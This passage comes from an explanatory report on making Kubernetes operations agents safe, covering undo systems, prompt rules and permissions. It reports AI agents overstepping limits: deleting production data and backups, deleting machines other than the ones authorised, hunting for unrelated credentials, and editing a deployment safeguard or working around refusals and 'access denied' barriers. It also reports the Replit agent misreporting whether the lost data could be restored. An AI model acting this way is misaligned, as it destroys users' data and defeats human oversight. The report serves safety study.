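Waghmare and Sufi also tested ways to undo an agent's edit after someone else has edited the same file. Restoring the whole file from a snapshot erased the later work in all eight cases. A second method restored the file only if nobody had edited it after the agent. It left all eight files unchanged, which preserved the later work but also the agent's mistake. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the latest version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs, and made no change in the four where they overlapped.

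In a database test, an agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's change also destroyed that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with its original state would not have revealed the loss.

These were small local tests, but Kubernetes has similar problems. Suppose the agent gives checkout a faulty new image (the packaged program that a container runs), and an engineer then raises checkout's memory limit. By default, `kubectl rollout undo` goes back one revision, so it removes the engineer's change and keeps the agent's faulty image. The command also doesn't restore the previous number of copies, because scaling a deployment doesn't create a revision.

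### How STRATUS undoes a failed repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system for repairing clusters in which undo is a central part. SREGym later included this system in its tests. It has four agents. A detection agent notices the failure and a diagnosis agent looks for the cause, both with read-only access. A mitigation agent plans and carries out the repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it makes things worse. Ordinary software decides which agent runs next.

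The central rule, transactional no-regression, needs a measure of how badly the system is doing. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as:

μ(s) = w₁ × (number of alerts) + w₂ × (number of broken service targets) + w₃ × (number of unhealthy machines)

The weights are positive numbers, and the severity is infinite if the whole system is down. Each repair attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or reverses as a whole:

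1. The mitigation agent records the current state, s_pre.
2. It runs its commands one after another, up to a limit of 20, which leaves the system in state s_post.
3. If μ(s_post) ≤ μ(s_pre), the changes stay.
4. Otherwise, the undo agent restores s_pre.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent tries to replace a faulty image. It scales the service to zero, installs another bad image and scales back up to three copies. Severity rises from 15 to 24, then to 30, so the undo agent reverses everything and severity returns to 15. In a successful upgrade, severity rises from 15 to 22, then falls to 11, and the changes stay.

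The formal guarantee is that μ(s) ≤ μ(s₀) for every state *s* visible outside a transaction, where μ measures severity and s₀ is the state when the failure was detected. This holds because reads don't change the state, a transaction is kept only if it doesn't raise the severity, and reversing a transaction restores the previous state.

This depends on three assumptions:

- Only one agent can make changes at a time.
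- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- Each transaction has a limited number of commands.

The second assumption matters most. STRATUS approximates it by saving each object's state on a stack before changing the object. To undo changes, it restores the saved states newest first. If the agent has changed checkout's image from version 1 to 2 and then to 3, this order returns it to version 1. The reverse order would leave it at version 2.

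The software also blocks actions that it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace, and makes some others reversible, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to undo changes perfectly when an application keeps its own state or interacts with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

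A change can destroy data even if every setting is later restored. If the agent scales the shop's cart program to zero and the undo agent scales it back up, every Kubernetes object returns to its old settings, but the carts are lost because they were held in memory.

The severity score can also hide harm. Suppose every weight is 1 and the shop has three alerts. If a repair clears two of them but breaks the refund program, which raises one new alert, the severity falls from 3 to 2 and the system keeps the change. A fault can also spread on its own while the agent works, which would raise the severity and could make the system reverse a good repair. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that only agents change the state.

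### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated failures, then removed parts of it:

| Share of problems solved | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, while adding undo solved another six. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs make a system progressively harder to fix. This is plausible, because if the first attempt stops the database, the second has to fix that as well as the original fault.

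On ITBench, being able to undo changes made no difference to the success rate. Restarting the affected pods cleared the fault in eight of the problems, so the agent rarely needed to try anything more destructive. It also noticed many of its own mistakes, such as changing an image to one that didn't exist, and corrected them on the next attempt.

The AIOpsLab result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The whole difference comes from six problems. The full system's score also fell to between 33% and 56% when the researchers raised the randomness setting for the model's output. The benchmark's reference agent, which had no undo, solved 46.2% of the problems, twice as many as STRATUS without undo. The difference may therefore partly reflect how much STRATUS's particular design relies on undo.

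Like the Sock Shop study, the experiment counted repaired faults, not harm. Chen and colleagues rightly warn that side effects that raise no alert may go unnoticed without their rule, but the rule doesn't detect them either. A hidden misconfiguration adds nothing to the severity score, so it stays if the rest of the repair works.

### Watching for a few seconds

Odmark and colleagues include a similar idea in their measurement framework for Kubernetes agents. Before an agent makes a change that doesn't need approval, a controller takes a snapshot. The controller then watches the service levels "in the seconds that follow" and restores the snapshot if they get worse. On its next turn, the agent receives a message explaining the reversal. After two reversals in the same incident, the next attempt has to wait for a person.

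The controller handles one object at a time. It handles only Deployments, ConfigMaps (which store ordinary configuration) and Secrets (which store passwords and keys). Changes that involve several objects need approval from a simulated human.

Odmark and colleagues did not test whether the controller prevents harm. Their main experiment compared 60 runs with reports of past incidents to 60 without, and both groups used the controller, so the experiment could not measure what the controller added. The reports raised the average score by 3.9 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance. They clearly helped with one of the three faults, a missing key in a Secret.

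A short watch works best for changes that break something at once, such as an image that won't start. It would miss these:

| Change | Why nothing happens at first | When customers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout's processor limit is too low | Traffic is light in the afternoon | At the eight o'clock peak |
| A new version leaks memory | The pods start with plenty to spare | Hours later, when they reach their limit |
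| A password in a Secret is wrong | Running pods already loaded the old one | At the next restart |
| The nightly backup is off | Customers don't use backups | When the shop needs to restore one |

If a checkout pod starts at 200 MB, has a limit of 500 MB and leaks 2 MB a minute, it runs for two and a half hours before the operating system kills it. During a sixty-second watch at the start, its memory use would rise by 1%.

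The controller also keeps changes that are wrong but do no immediate damage. In some of Odmark and colleagues' runs, reports on old memory shortages misled the agent into raising a memory limit when the problem was the processor limit. That change wouldn't make service levels worse, so the controller wouldn't reverse it.

Monitoring the cluster for longer after a change catches more problems, but it also gives other people more time to build on the change, and restoring a snapshot can then erase their work. If the system locks everyone else out during monitoring, as STRATUS does with its own agents, other repairs have to wait. A reasonable compromise is to reverse bad changes automatically for the first few minutes, then keep the snapshot and let an engineer decide whether to restore it.

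### Changes spread over several systems

Suppose the agent moves the shop to a new payment company. It edits checkout's configuration, adds a column to the orders database and registers the shop's web address with the company. If the last step fails, the agent has to reverse the other two. Mraz and colleagues point out that reverting each system on its own is well understood, but undoing the whole task means returning every system to the same logical point. If the harness restores the old database but leaves the new configuration, checkout may look for a column that no longer exists.

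Some of these systems offer no snapshots. The usual alternative is compensation, which pairs each action with one that offsets it, such as cancelling a booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that logs every action an agent takes. After a failure, the software first retries and looks for an alternative. If neither works, it runs the compensating actions in reverse order and reports to the agent what it did. Developers can specify the pairs, or a language model can suggest them.

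Perera and colleagues compared the recovery software with putting recovery instructions in the agent's prompt. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, an ordinary agent succeeded 82% of the time, with or without the instructions, and an agent with the software succeeded 97% of the time. On retail tasks, the ordinary agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 91% with the instructions and 100% with the software. Handing a task to a human could also count as success. Some of the gain may come from retries rather than compensation.

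Results were worse for a harder rollback. The agent had to book flights for three people, the third booking always failed, and it then had to cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the recovery software succeeded in two of three runs and the prompted agent in none. With GPT-5.4, the more capable model, both failed every time. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that recovery software can fail too. In these tests, it relied on a language model to find the compensating actions and their inputs.

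The software also makes the risky assumption that an action has no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless actions, such as printing a line of text, wouldn't cause errors. On a cluster, the rollback could skip a script that emptied the orders table without giving a warning. STRATUS refuses any action without an inverse, which is much safer but also rules out some legitimate work.

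### When another agent has used the change

Rollback becomes harder when several agents work at once. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a live Kubernetes cluster. One agent was repairing deployments that had a bad image while another was preparing a canary, a trial copy of a service that will later receive a small share of the traffic. The second agent copied the service's image before the first had repaired the service. Both agents reported success, but the canary had the bad image. It had no running pods, so no alarm would go off until the next release sent customers to it.

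The same could happen after a rollback. If an agent deploys a bad image to the checkout service and another agent copies that image elsewhere, restoring checkout doesn't repair the copy. The first agent's record of its own changes doesn't include the copy.

As a remedy, Mraz and colleagues propose tracking each task's state footprint, meaning everything the task reads and writes. When one task fails, the software would undo its changes and those of any task that had read them, and leave unrelated work alone. Every system involved would label its changes with the task's identifier so the software could find them. This depends on databases and outside services adding such features, and the paper's experiments tested coding agents, not rollback on clusters.

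CoAgent is closer to something a cluster operator could use. Before each write, the software registers a way to reverse it, such as reapplying the configuration that the write replaces. An agent receives a notice if another agent later changes something it has read, and it then decides whether its own work needs correcting. The software itself undoes and reorders writes that happened in the wrong sequence. Across ten workloads where agents interfered with one another, uncoordinated agents passed 13% of trials. CoAgent came within 5% of the correctness of running the agents one at a time, and was 1.4 times as fast. It still relies on the model's judgement, and with an inexpensive model, agents misjudged whether a notice mattered in 5% of trials.

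Agents that don't coordinate can keep undoing each other's work. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one agent trying to delete a virtual machine and another trying to delete and recreate it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent fails and keeps retrying until it deletes the replacement. An error message that identified the second agent's goal would give the first agent a reason to stop.

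### Does undo make it safe to experiment?

Chen and colleagues argue that their rule lets an agent attempt ambitious repairs and learn from the results "without the risk of digging a deeper hole". This is partly right, because an agent that can return to its starting point won't add one failed repair to another. That is probably why undo helped on AIOpsLab.

But the guarantee covers only the states that other agents see between transactions, and customers can also be affected during a transaction. When severity went from 15 to 24 to 30 and back to 15, the guarantee held even though the service had no running copies for part of that time. The limit on a transaction is also set in commands, not minutes or affected users, and twenty slow commands can take a long time.

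Each retry can add to the downtime, even if the agent reverses every failed change. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five times in more than 30%. Suppose the shop's catalogue is broken, and each failed repair also stops checkout for three minutes before the agent reverses it. Five failures would use up 15 of the 43 minutes of downtime the shop allows for the month. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme seems sensible in classing actions that affect availability as "hard to recover", even when the setting is easy to restore.

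Testing the repair on a copy first would avoid much of this exposure, but Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can simply fork a live cluster, with its traffic and data, and merge the result back. When it can, STRATUS uses Kubernetes' dry-run option, which processes a command without storing the change. This catches invalid commands but can't show how the change would affect customers' payments.

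Restoring configuration doesn't restore data either. Suppose the agent mistakenly connects checkout to an empty database, and the harness reverses the change ten minutes later. The configuration is now as it was, but ten minutes of orders are in the wrong database. Someone has to find them and copy them to the right one before the shop can send the goods.

If the agent deletes the orders themselves, the shop needs a backup, which won't include orders placed after it was made. With a nightly backup at 2 a.m. and a deletion at 3 p.m., the shop loses thirteen hours of orders. The payment company still has a record of the charges, so staff could work out who paid and how much, but perhaps not what they bought. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before every destructive action. It acknowledges that restoring a snapshot can't reverse effects on outside systems, such as sent emails, and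 recommends human approval for actions with irreversible effects.

The shop's owner could let an agent experiment fairly freely with settings that are easy to restore, at quiet times and on services that can tolerate a short interruption. She could also delay deletions so that they can be undone for a while. If a program seems unused, the agent could scale it to zero copies and keep its data for a week, so that anyone who still needs the program has time to report the problem.

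## How well do written rules hold when nothing enforces them?

The shop's owner could put that precaution in the agent's prompt: "Never delete a program's data until the program has been at zero copies for a week." The rule is quick to write, and the agent will probably obey it nearly every time. But one lapse is enough to lose the data, and it could come two hours into a failed repair, on a cluster that has run out of disk space.

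### An influence on the output

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text the model has received, including the owner's rule. The rule makes some commands less likely, but the alert, the logs and the agent's own earlier commands also change the probabilities, sometimes in the opposite direction. No separate step checks the finished command against the rule. If the model outputs `kubectl delete pvc orders-data` and neither the harness nor the account's permissions forbid it, the harness runs it.

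Suppose a written rule cuts the chance that a command is forbidden from one in 100 to one in 10,000. An agent that issues 200 commands a day would still run a forbidden one about every 50 days.

Developers train models to give the system prompt (the standing instructions) priority over other text. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reviews research on how well this works. Wallace and colleagues found that such training made models more resistant to prompt injection. But Mu and colleagues found that models often break system-prompt rules when other inputs conflict with them, even when nobody is attacking. Geng and colleagues found that signs of authority or expertise in a message influenced models more than its official rank did.

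A rule can still have a very strong effect. According to the same review, stricter instructions reduced cheating on a set of coding tests from over 85% to as little as 1%. In another experiment, an instruction not to cheat lowered the pass rate on security puzzles by 29%, presumably because some of the earlier passes had come from cheating. An owner can't tell from a rule's wording how much effect it will have.

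### Rules that fade in a long session

An agent may follow a rule at first and then stop later in the session. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports 4,416 trials with models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In long sessions, the models became less likely to obey rules against doing something, but they kept following rules that required an action. The tools in the trials returned fixed, made-up results, and software scored the runs by matching text instead of having another model judge them.

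A possible reason is that obeying a requirement adds examples to the session for the model to imitate. If the agent is instructed to check the pods after each change, every check is such an example. Obeying "never delete anything in `shop-prod`" adds no examples, so the rule appears only in the original instruction, which is further back in the session each turn.

If this holds for operations work, agents should keep following the instructions to plan, go one step at a time and confirm each change for longer than they follow a ban on deletion. The owner could try turning the ban into a procedure, such as "before any delete command, list what it will remove and ask me." The harness could also repeat the rule at intervals. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues found that a reminder every five steps made coding agents follow a plan more closely, though they did not test prohibitions.

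An agent can also lose a rule when its session is summarized. When a session becomes too long for the model, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. A rule in the standing prompt normally survives this, but the summary may omit an instruction that an engineer typed during the session, such as "leave the database alone today", while it still applies.

### Rules that stand in the way of the job

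An agent can also have the rule in its context, restate it correctly and still break it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for this by giving the agent an ordinary task and a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule. Nobody tells the agent to break the rule. The benchmark targets agents that understand the restriction, so stating the rule more clearly in the prompt wouldn't solve the problem.

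A score for completed work can hide such violations. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces a benchmark that checks every step an agent takes against written regulations, while messages put pressure on the agent through tactics such as urgency or appeals to authority. When several kinds of pressure were combined, agents running GPT-4o completed 96.8% of their tasks but had a compliance score of only 38.5%. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably do better.

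Newer models still work around obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of that model's safety tests, describes a test in which an agent that has just met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, should stop. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that surround the model in its products.

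In a related test, a second model blocked the agent's command, explained that it was unsafe, and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra, so the improvement didn't come from training on them.

One of OpenAI's examples is close to cluster work. A user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard in the deployment script allowed production deployments only from the main branch. Astra added an exception to the script, then tried to deploy. A safeguard that an agent can edit depends on the agent's compliance, just as an instruction in the prompt does.

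Owners sometimes weaken their own written rules without realising it, by also telling the agent to persist. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol's tendency to go beyond the user's intentions could be stronger when the system prompt emphasised persistence. If a prompt contains both "do not stop until checkout is healthy" and "do not touch the database", the model has to choose between them when the database is the problem.

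### Cases the rule doesn't mention

No list of rules covers everything an agent might do, so much depends on what the agent assumes about actions the rules don't mention. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work partly to a model "assuming that actions are allowed unless they're explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". A human engineer told not to delete the orders database wouldn't assume that she may delete its backups.

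The UK's AI Security Institute measured how much an explicit instruction can change an agent's behavior. It gave Astra difficult security puzzles in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. These were hacking exercises, which are very different from maintenance, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. But the comparison is unusually direct, since the main difference was whether the instructions mentioned the internet.

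The explicit rule cut violations by about 97%, which is a strong argument for writing it, but the agent still broke it twice. The rule worked so well because the institute knew which case to cover. The shop owner would have to consider that the cart program keeps carts in memory before she could write a rule about restarting it.

### The right rule and the wrong object

An agent acting on a false assumption can break a rule it is trying to follow. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases. The Decoder reported that the agent tried to point the `$HOME` variable to a temporary folder and accidentally deleted the user's whole home directory. The users had given the agent full access without a sandbox. A rule against deleting users' files would not have helped much, because the agent mistook the files for temporary ones.

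OpenAI describes a similar mistake inside the company. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three specific virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The agent couldn't find those names in one namespace, so it guessed and substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code, then acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

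Stronger wording can't fix this type of failure, because an agent that thinks it is in staging has no reason to apply "NEVER delete production data". A rule that makes the agent look up what it is about to change has a better chance of working. For example, the rule could require the agent to print the cluster, the namespace and the object's owner before each write, and to stop if any of them differs from the request. The agent might skip this step, but if it doesn't, the correct names will be in its context when it chooses the next command.

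### What agents do with an unclear request

UnderspecBench measures what happens when instructions leave something unspecified. Its 69 task families draw on documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools, and include deleting old branches, silencing an alert and restarting a deployment. Ji and colleagues worded the request in each family 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action (four levels), how precisely it identified the object (four levels) and whether it placed the work on a contained or a shared system.

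The researchers gave all 2,208 prompts to five agent-model combinations, with approval of individual actions switched off. Tools such as git were real, and the simulated `kubectl` reproduced the real tool's options, messages and exit codes.

| Agent and model | Only the intended change | Wrong or excessive change | No change | Asked a question | Wrong or excessive, as a share of runs that acted |
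|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 52.3% | 38.3% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 42.5% | 10.5% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 16.9% | 1.7% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 44.5% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 68% |

Agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract mistakenly applies the first range to all runs, while the introduction limits it to runs in which the agent acted, which the results support. For example, the Codex agent acted in 48.1% of its runs and made a wrong or excessive change in 32.6% of them all, which is 67.8% of the runs in which it acted.

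Vague descriptions of the object did the most harm. Among runs that acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request named the object exactly, compared with 75.1% when the description was vaguest, such as "the old one" where several old ones existed. Vagueness about the action mattered less. It lowered the share of correct runs among those that acted from 50.9% to 29.4%, while vagueness about the object lowered it from 67.9% to 8.6%. An agent can often work out what to do with a named deployment, but it can't tell which of three deployments the user meant.

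The agents picked up on this gap to some extent and asked more questions as the object became less clear. But they weren't noticeably more careful when the request placed the work on a shared system, where a mistake would spread. Outright refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing name gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while a warning about how far a mistake could spread doesn't. For the shop, "this is the live site" is therefore probably too weak as a safety instruction, and "ask before you change the live site" is better because it at least specifies what the agent should do.

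The rate of excessive changes also varied widely with the type of system. It was between 14.4% and 37.6% for work such as managing code or build files, 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, capacity and monitoring. Ji and colleagues treat the 77.2% figure as a trend rather than a precise estimate because it comes from a handful of task families. They attribute it to shared settings. For example, to silence one alert, an agent may edit a file that controls all of them.

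The researchers propose, but did not test, training models to ask when a target is unclear, giving agents a dedicated tool for asking questions, and having the operating system block destructive calls. Their results give rough evidence about the question tool. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, which the researchers guess is because Codex makes asking easier. Wrong or excessive changes were about as common in both harnesses (32.6% and 32.2%), but 15.5% of runs were correct in Codex, compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. The extra questions seem to have replaced good actions more than bad ones. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the question tool, because somebody would answer in real use, but the benchmark counted a run that ended in a question as one with no action.

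All five combinations used small or older models, and each task had only one action counted as correct, so the scoring may have penalised some reasonable alternatives. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. However, naming the object had such a large effect that it would be surprising if the effect disappeared in newer models.

### What training adds to a prompt

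Developers can also train a model to be careful, so that it needs fewer instructions. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits in the middle of a job. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI responded by training the model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while it worked, and rewarding the model if it didn't undo them. OpenAI also added instructions to the harness telling the agent to clear up such conflicts with the user first.

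OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares four models, scored from 0 to 1:

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves the user's work when cleaning up after a long job |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.12 higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on the basic test, but it did worse on the harder test, where the agent had to remove its own changes and leave the user's alone. OpenAI later trained models specifically to undo their own work after long jobs. The score rose, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in over 40% of these deliberately difficult runs. Training seems to have helped most in the situations it covered, so careful behaviour in one kind of task is weak evidence of careful behaviour in another.

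For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to train the model to be cautious instead of relying on extra prompting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5, which had the extra prompting. Both scored 0.44 on a combined measure that also required a correct result. Because the model and the prompt changed together, the comparison can't show how much of the 0.05 difference the old prompt would have recovered. It does suggest that training can replace most of a prompt's effect on a behaviour the developer has targeted.

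The clearest comparison of training and written rules is in OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra. Agents did office work in email, browsers and business software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model with and without a written policy on when to stop and get the user's approval.

| Runs with an unintended outcome | No policy | Written policy |
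|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

For the three older models, the written policy cut unintended outcomes by more than half. Astra did better without the policy than any of the older models did with it. The policy may have added little for Astra because its training had already taught it most of what the policy required. OpenAI also trains its models to follow such policies, so the figures for the older models reflect some training as well.

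The policy's effect varied by type of harm. It reduced Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and cut destructive actions by all three older models from between 2.4% and 2.9% to zero. But service disruption, the category closest to the shop's worries, hardly changed, going from 0.8% to 1.0% for Sol and from zero to 0.3% for Astra. These rates are too low to show that the policy made disruption worse. One explanation is that an agent can recognise a purchase and stop to ask, but often doesn't know that a command will disrupt a service until after running it.

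OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with both models, using simulated tool responses. It counted the tasks in which a model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. There were 73 for Sol and 34 for Astra, which is about one in 1,600 for Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so some of its good behaviour may not carry over to real work. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI excluded the runs in which either model's reasoning mentioned that possibility.

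Anthropic's models show a similar trend. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, describes it as the best-aligned model Anthropic had released but also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk, partly because a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. In a later card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but it also wrote that the more recent Mythos 5 still sometimes took them. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the rate of incidents in its monitoring below 0.01% of model outputs and concluded that the model had been trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

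Both companies were testing their own products, but both published unflattering results, including a model that overstepped more often than its predecessor. Training has clearly reduced the rate of violations. Like a written rule, though, training only changes what the model is likely to output, and nothing stops a forbidden command if the model issues one.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but the agent deleted the application's production data during the freeze. Ji and colleagues list the deletion among the cases where an agent took an irreversible action on a live system.

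Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin's own posts, which included screenshots of the session, are the source for how often and how firmly he had stated the freeze.

The agent's account deserves much less weight. It wrote that it had panicked, and news reports repeated this as a confession. It also told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. That error is a reason to doubt its explanation of the deletion too. When somebody asks a model to explain an earlier action, it writes a plausible explanation from the text of the session. People often explain bad mistakes by saying they panicked, so a model is likely to write the same thing whatever happened.

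The freeze existed only as text, while the agent could still change the production database. The freeze was also a prohibition given during a project that lasted many days, so the incident fits the evidence on rules that fade. But the agent may equally have had the freeze in its context and prioritized fixing a problem, and it isn't clear from the public record which happened. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, a safeguard that doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

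### PocketOS and the token

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the data. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

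The data loss is well supported, because Railway had to recover the data. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway restored it, apparently in full, and announced new policies and safeguards. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, put the disruption at 30 hours, based on Crane's post. The AI Incident Database still uses "reportedly" when describing the agent's role and the model it ran.

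Most details of the session come from Crane, who says one call to Railway deleted everything in nine seconds. A commentary on bubbles.town gives the fullest sequence of events. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment when its credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of disk storage. It searched for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

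When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. If the list is accurate, the rules were somewhere in the text the model had received, but that doesn't show that the agent considered them before the deletion and chose to ignore them. The list would look much the same whether the agent had identified the risk and carried on, or had mistaken the target for part of staging, where a rule about production data wouldn't have seemed relevant.

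Some readers replied that the agent's disobedience was a distraction and that the real cause was the token's excessive permissions. As the bubbles.town commentary points out, the token was meant to add and remove web addresses, but it could also delete production storage. Railway asked for no confirmation and didn't restrict the token to one environment. It also kept the backups in the same volume as the data, so a single deletion removed both. On this view, any faulty script that used the token could have done the same damage.

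This better explains why the mistake was so destructive. A token that could only manage web addresses would have stopped the deletion, whatever the agent believed or its prompt contained. It doesn't fully excuse the agent, because an ordinary script wouldn't have searched an unrelated file for a credential. Agents do this quite often. In OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, an agent whose job couldn't read its files searched hidden folders for saved credentials and copied them to another machine. OpenAI also found that flags for credential searches were more frequent with Astra than with Sol, although most other kinds of flag became rarer. An owner assessing what her agent can do therefore has to count every credential it could find, as well as the ones she gave it.

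Crane blamed the suppliers as well as the agent. His post describes failures at "two heavily-marketed vendors", so he and his critics disagree less than headlines about a rogue agent suggest.

### What a sentence can do that a permission can't

Written rules are still useful when nothing enforces them. Kubernetes permissions can control whether the agent may edit `checkout`, but they can't express "don't restart the cart program while customers have things in their carts", or "if two deployments look unused, ask me which one I meant". Those rules depend on the situation and on the owner's intentions, which the owner can describe in a sentence.

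Written rules are also quick and easy to change. OpenAI says it put its confirmation policy in the system message partly so that it could update the policy rapidly if a problem appeared, and so that developers could adapt it to their own products. At the shop, the owner could add "there is a flash sale until midnight, so don't scale anything down" at five in the afternoon. Writing and testing a software rule to do the same might take the rest of the evening.

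The effects can also be large. The confirmation policy removed more than half of the unintended outcomes for three models, and naming the object exactly helped more than anything else the researchers varied in UnderspecBench. Exact naming takes the owner only a few more words. For example, "Scale `checkout` in `shop-staging` to zero" leaves the agent much less to guess than "turn off the old checkout".

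An agent with a long list of warnings may ask about everything, and a person who has to answer forty questions a night will start answering them without reading. OpenAI stopped relying on the extra cautious prompting partly because it wanted GPT-5.6 to work more independently. The owner would do better with a few rules that name the systems and actions she cares about most, each with instructions for what the agent should do when it is unsure. For any rule that must never be broken, such as the one about deleting the orders, she also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model.

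## What do limits enforced outside the model add?

Kubernetes can enforce limits outside the model by checking every request before it stores a change. It applies the same checks to people, scripts and agents, whatever a model's prompt contains. These checks are good at keeping an agent away from resources it has no reason to touch, but much less effective at stopping it from making a bad change to a resource it is supposed to modify.

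### Two bad commands

Suppose the shop's agent makes two mistakes. On Monday, while clearing out the staging shop, it runs `kubectl delete deployment checkout -n shop-prod`, which would remove the live checkout. On Thursday, the owner asks it to cut costs, and it lowers the live checkout's processor limit from 1,000m (one core) to 400m. Checkout uses 200m on average but needs 700m at 8 p.m.

Both requests go to the API server. The Kubernetes documentation gives the order in which the server handles them:

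1. Authentication establishes which account sent the request.
2. Authorization decides whether that account may perform this action on this object.
3. Admission control examines the contents of the request and may alter or reject it.
4. The server validates the object and stores it.

Authentication stops neither command, because the agent has a valid login. But the choice of login decides how much the later stages can do. If the agent borrows an engineer's account, the server can't hold it to tighter rules than the engineer, and the cluster's audit log can't show which of them made a change. It would be safer to give the agent one account for staging and another for production, and have the harness supply only the one that the job needs. (PocketOS's token, which could delete storage although its job was to manage web addresses, shows what a wide credential can cost.)

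### Permissions

Monday's deletion fails at the second stage. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes role-based access control, in which a role lists permitted actions and a binding gives that role to an account. An ordinary role covers a single namespace. If the staging account's only role is for `shop-staging`, the server rejects the deletion with error 403 ("forbidden") and the live checkout keeps running, even though the agent mixed up the two shops.

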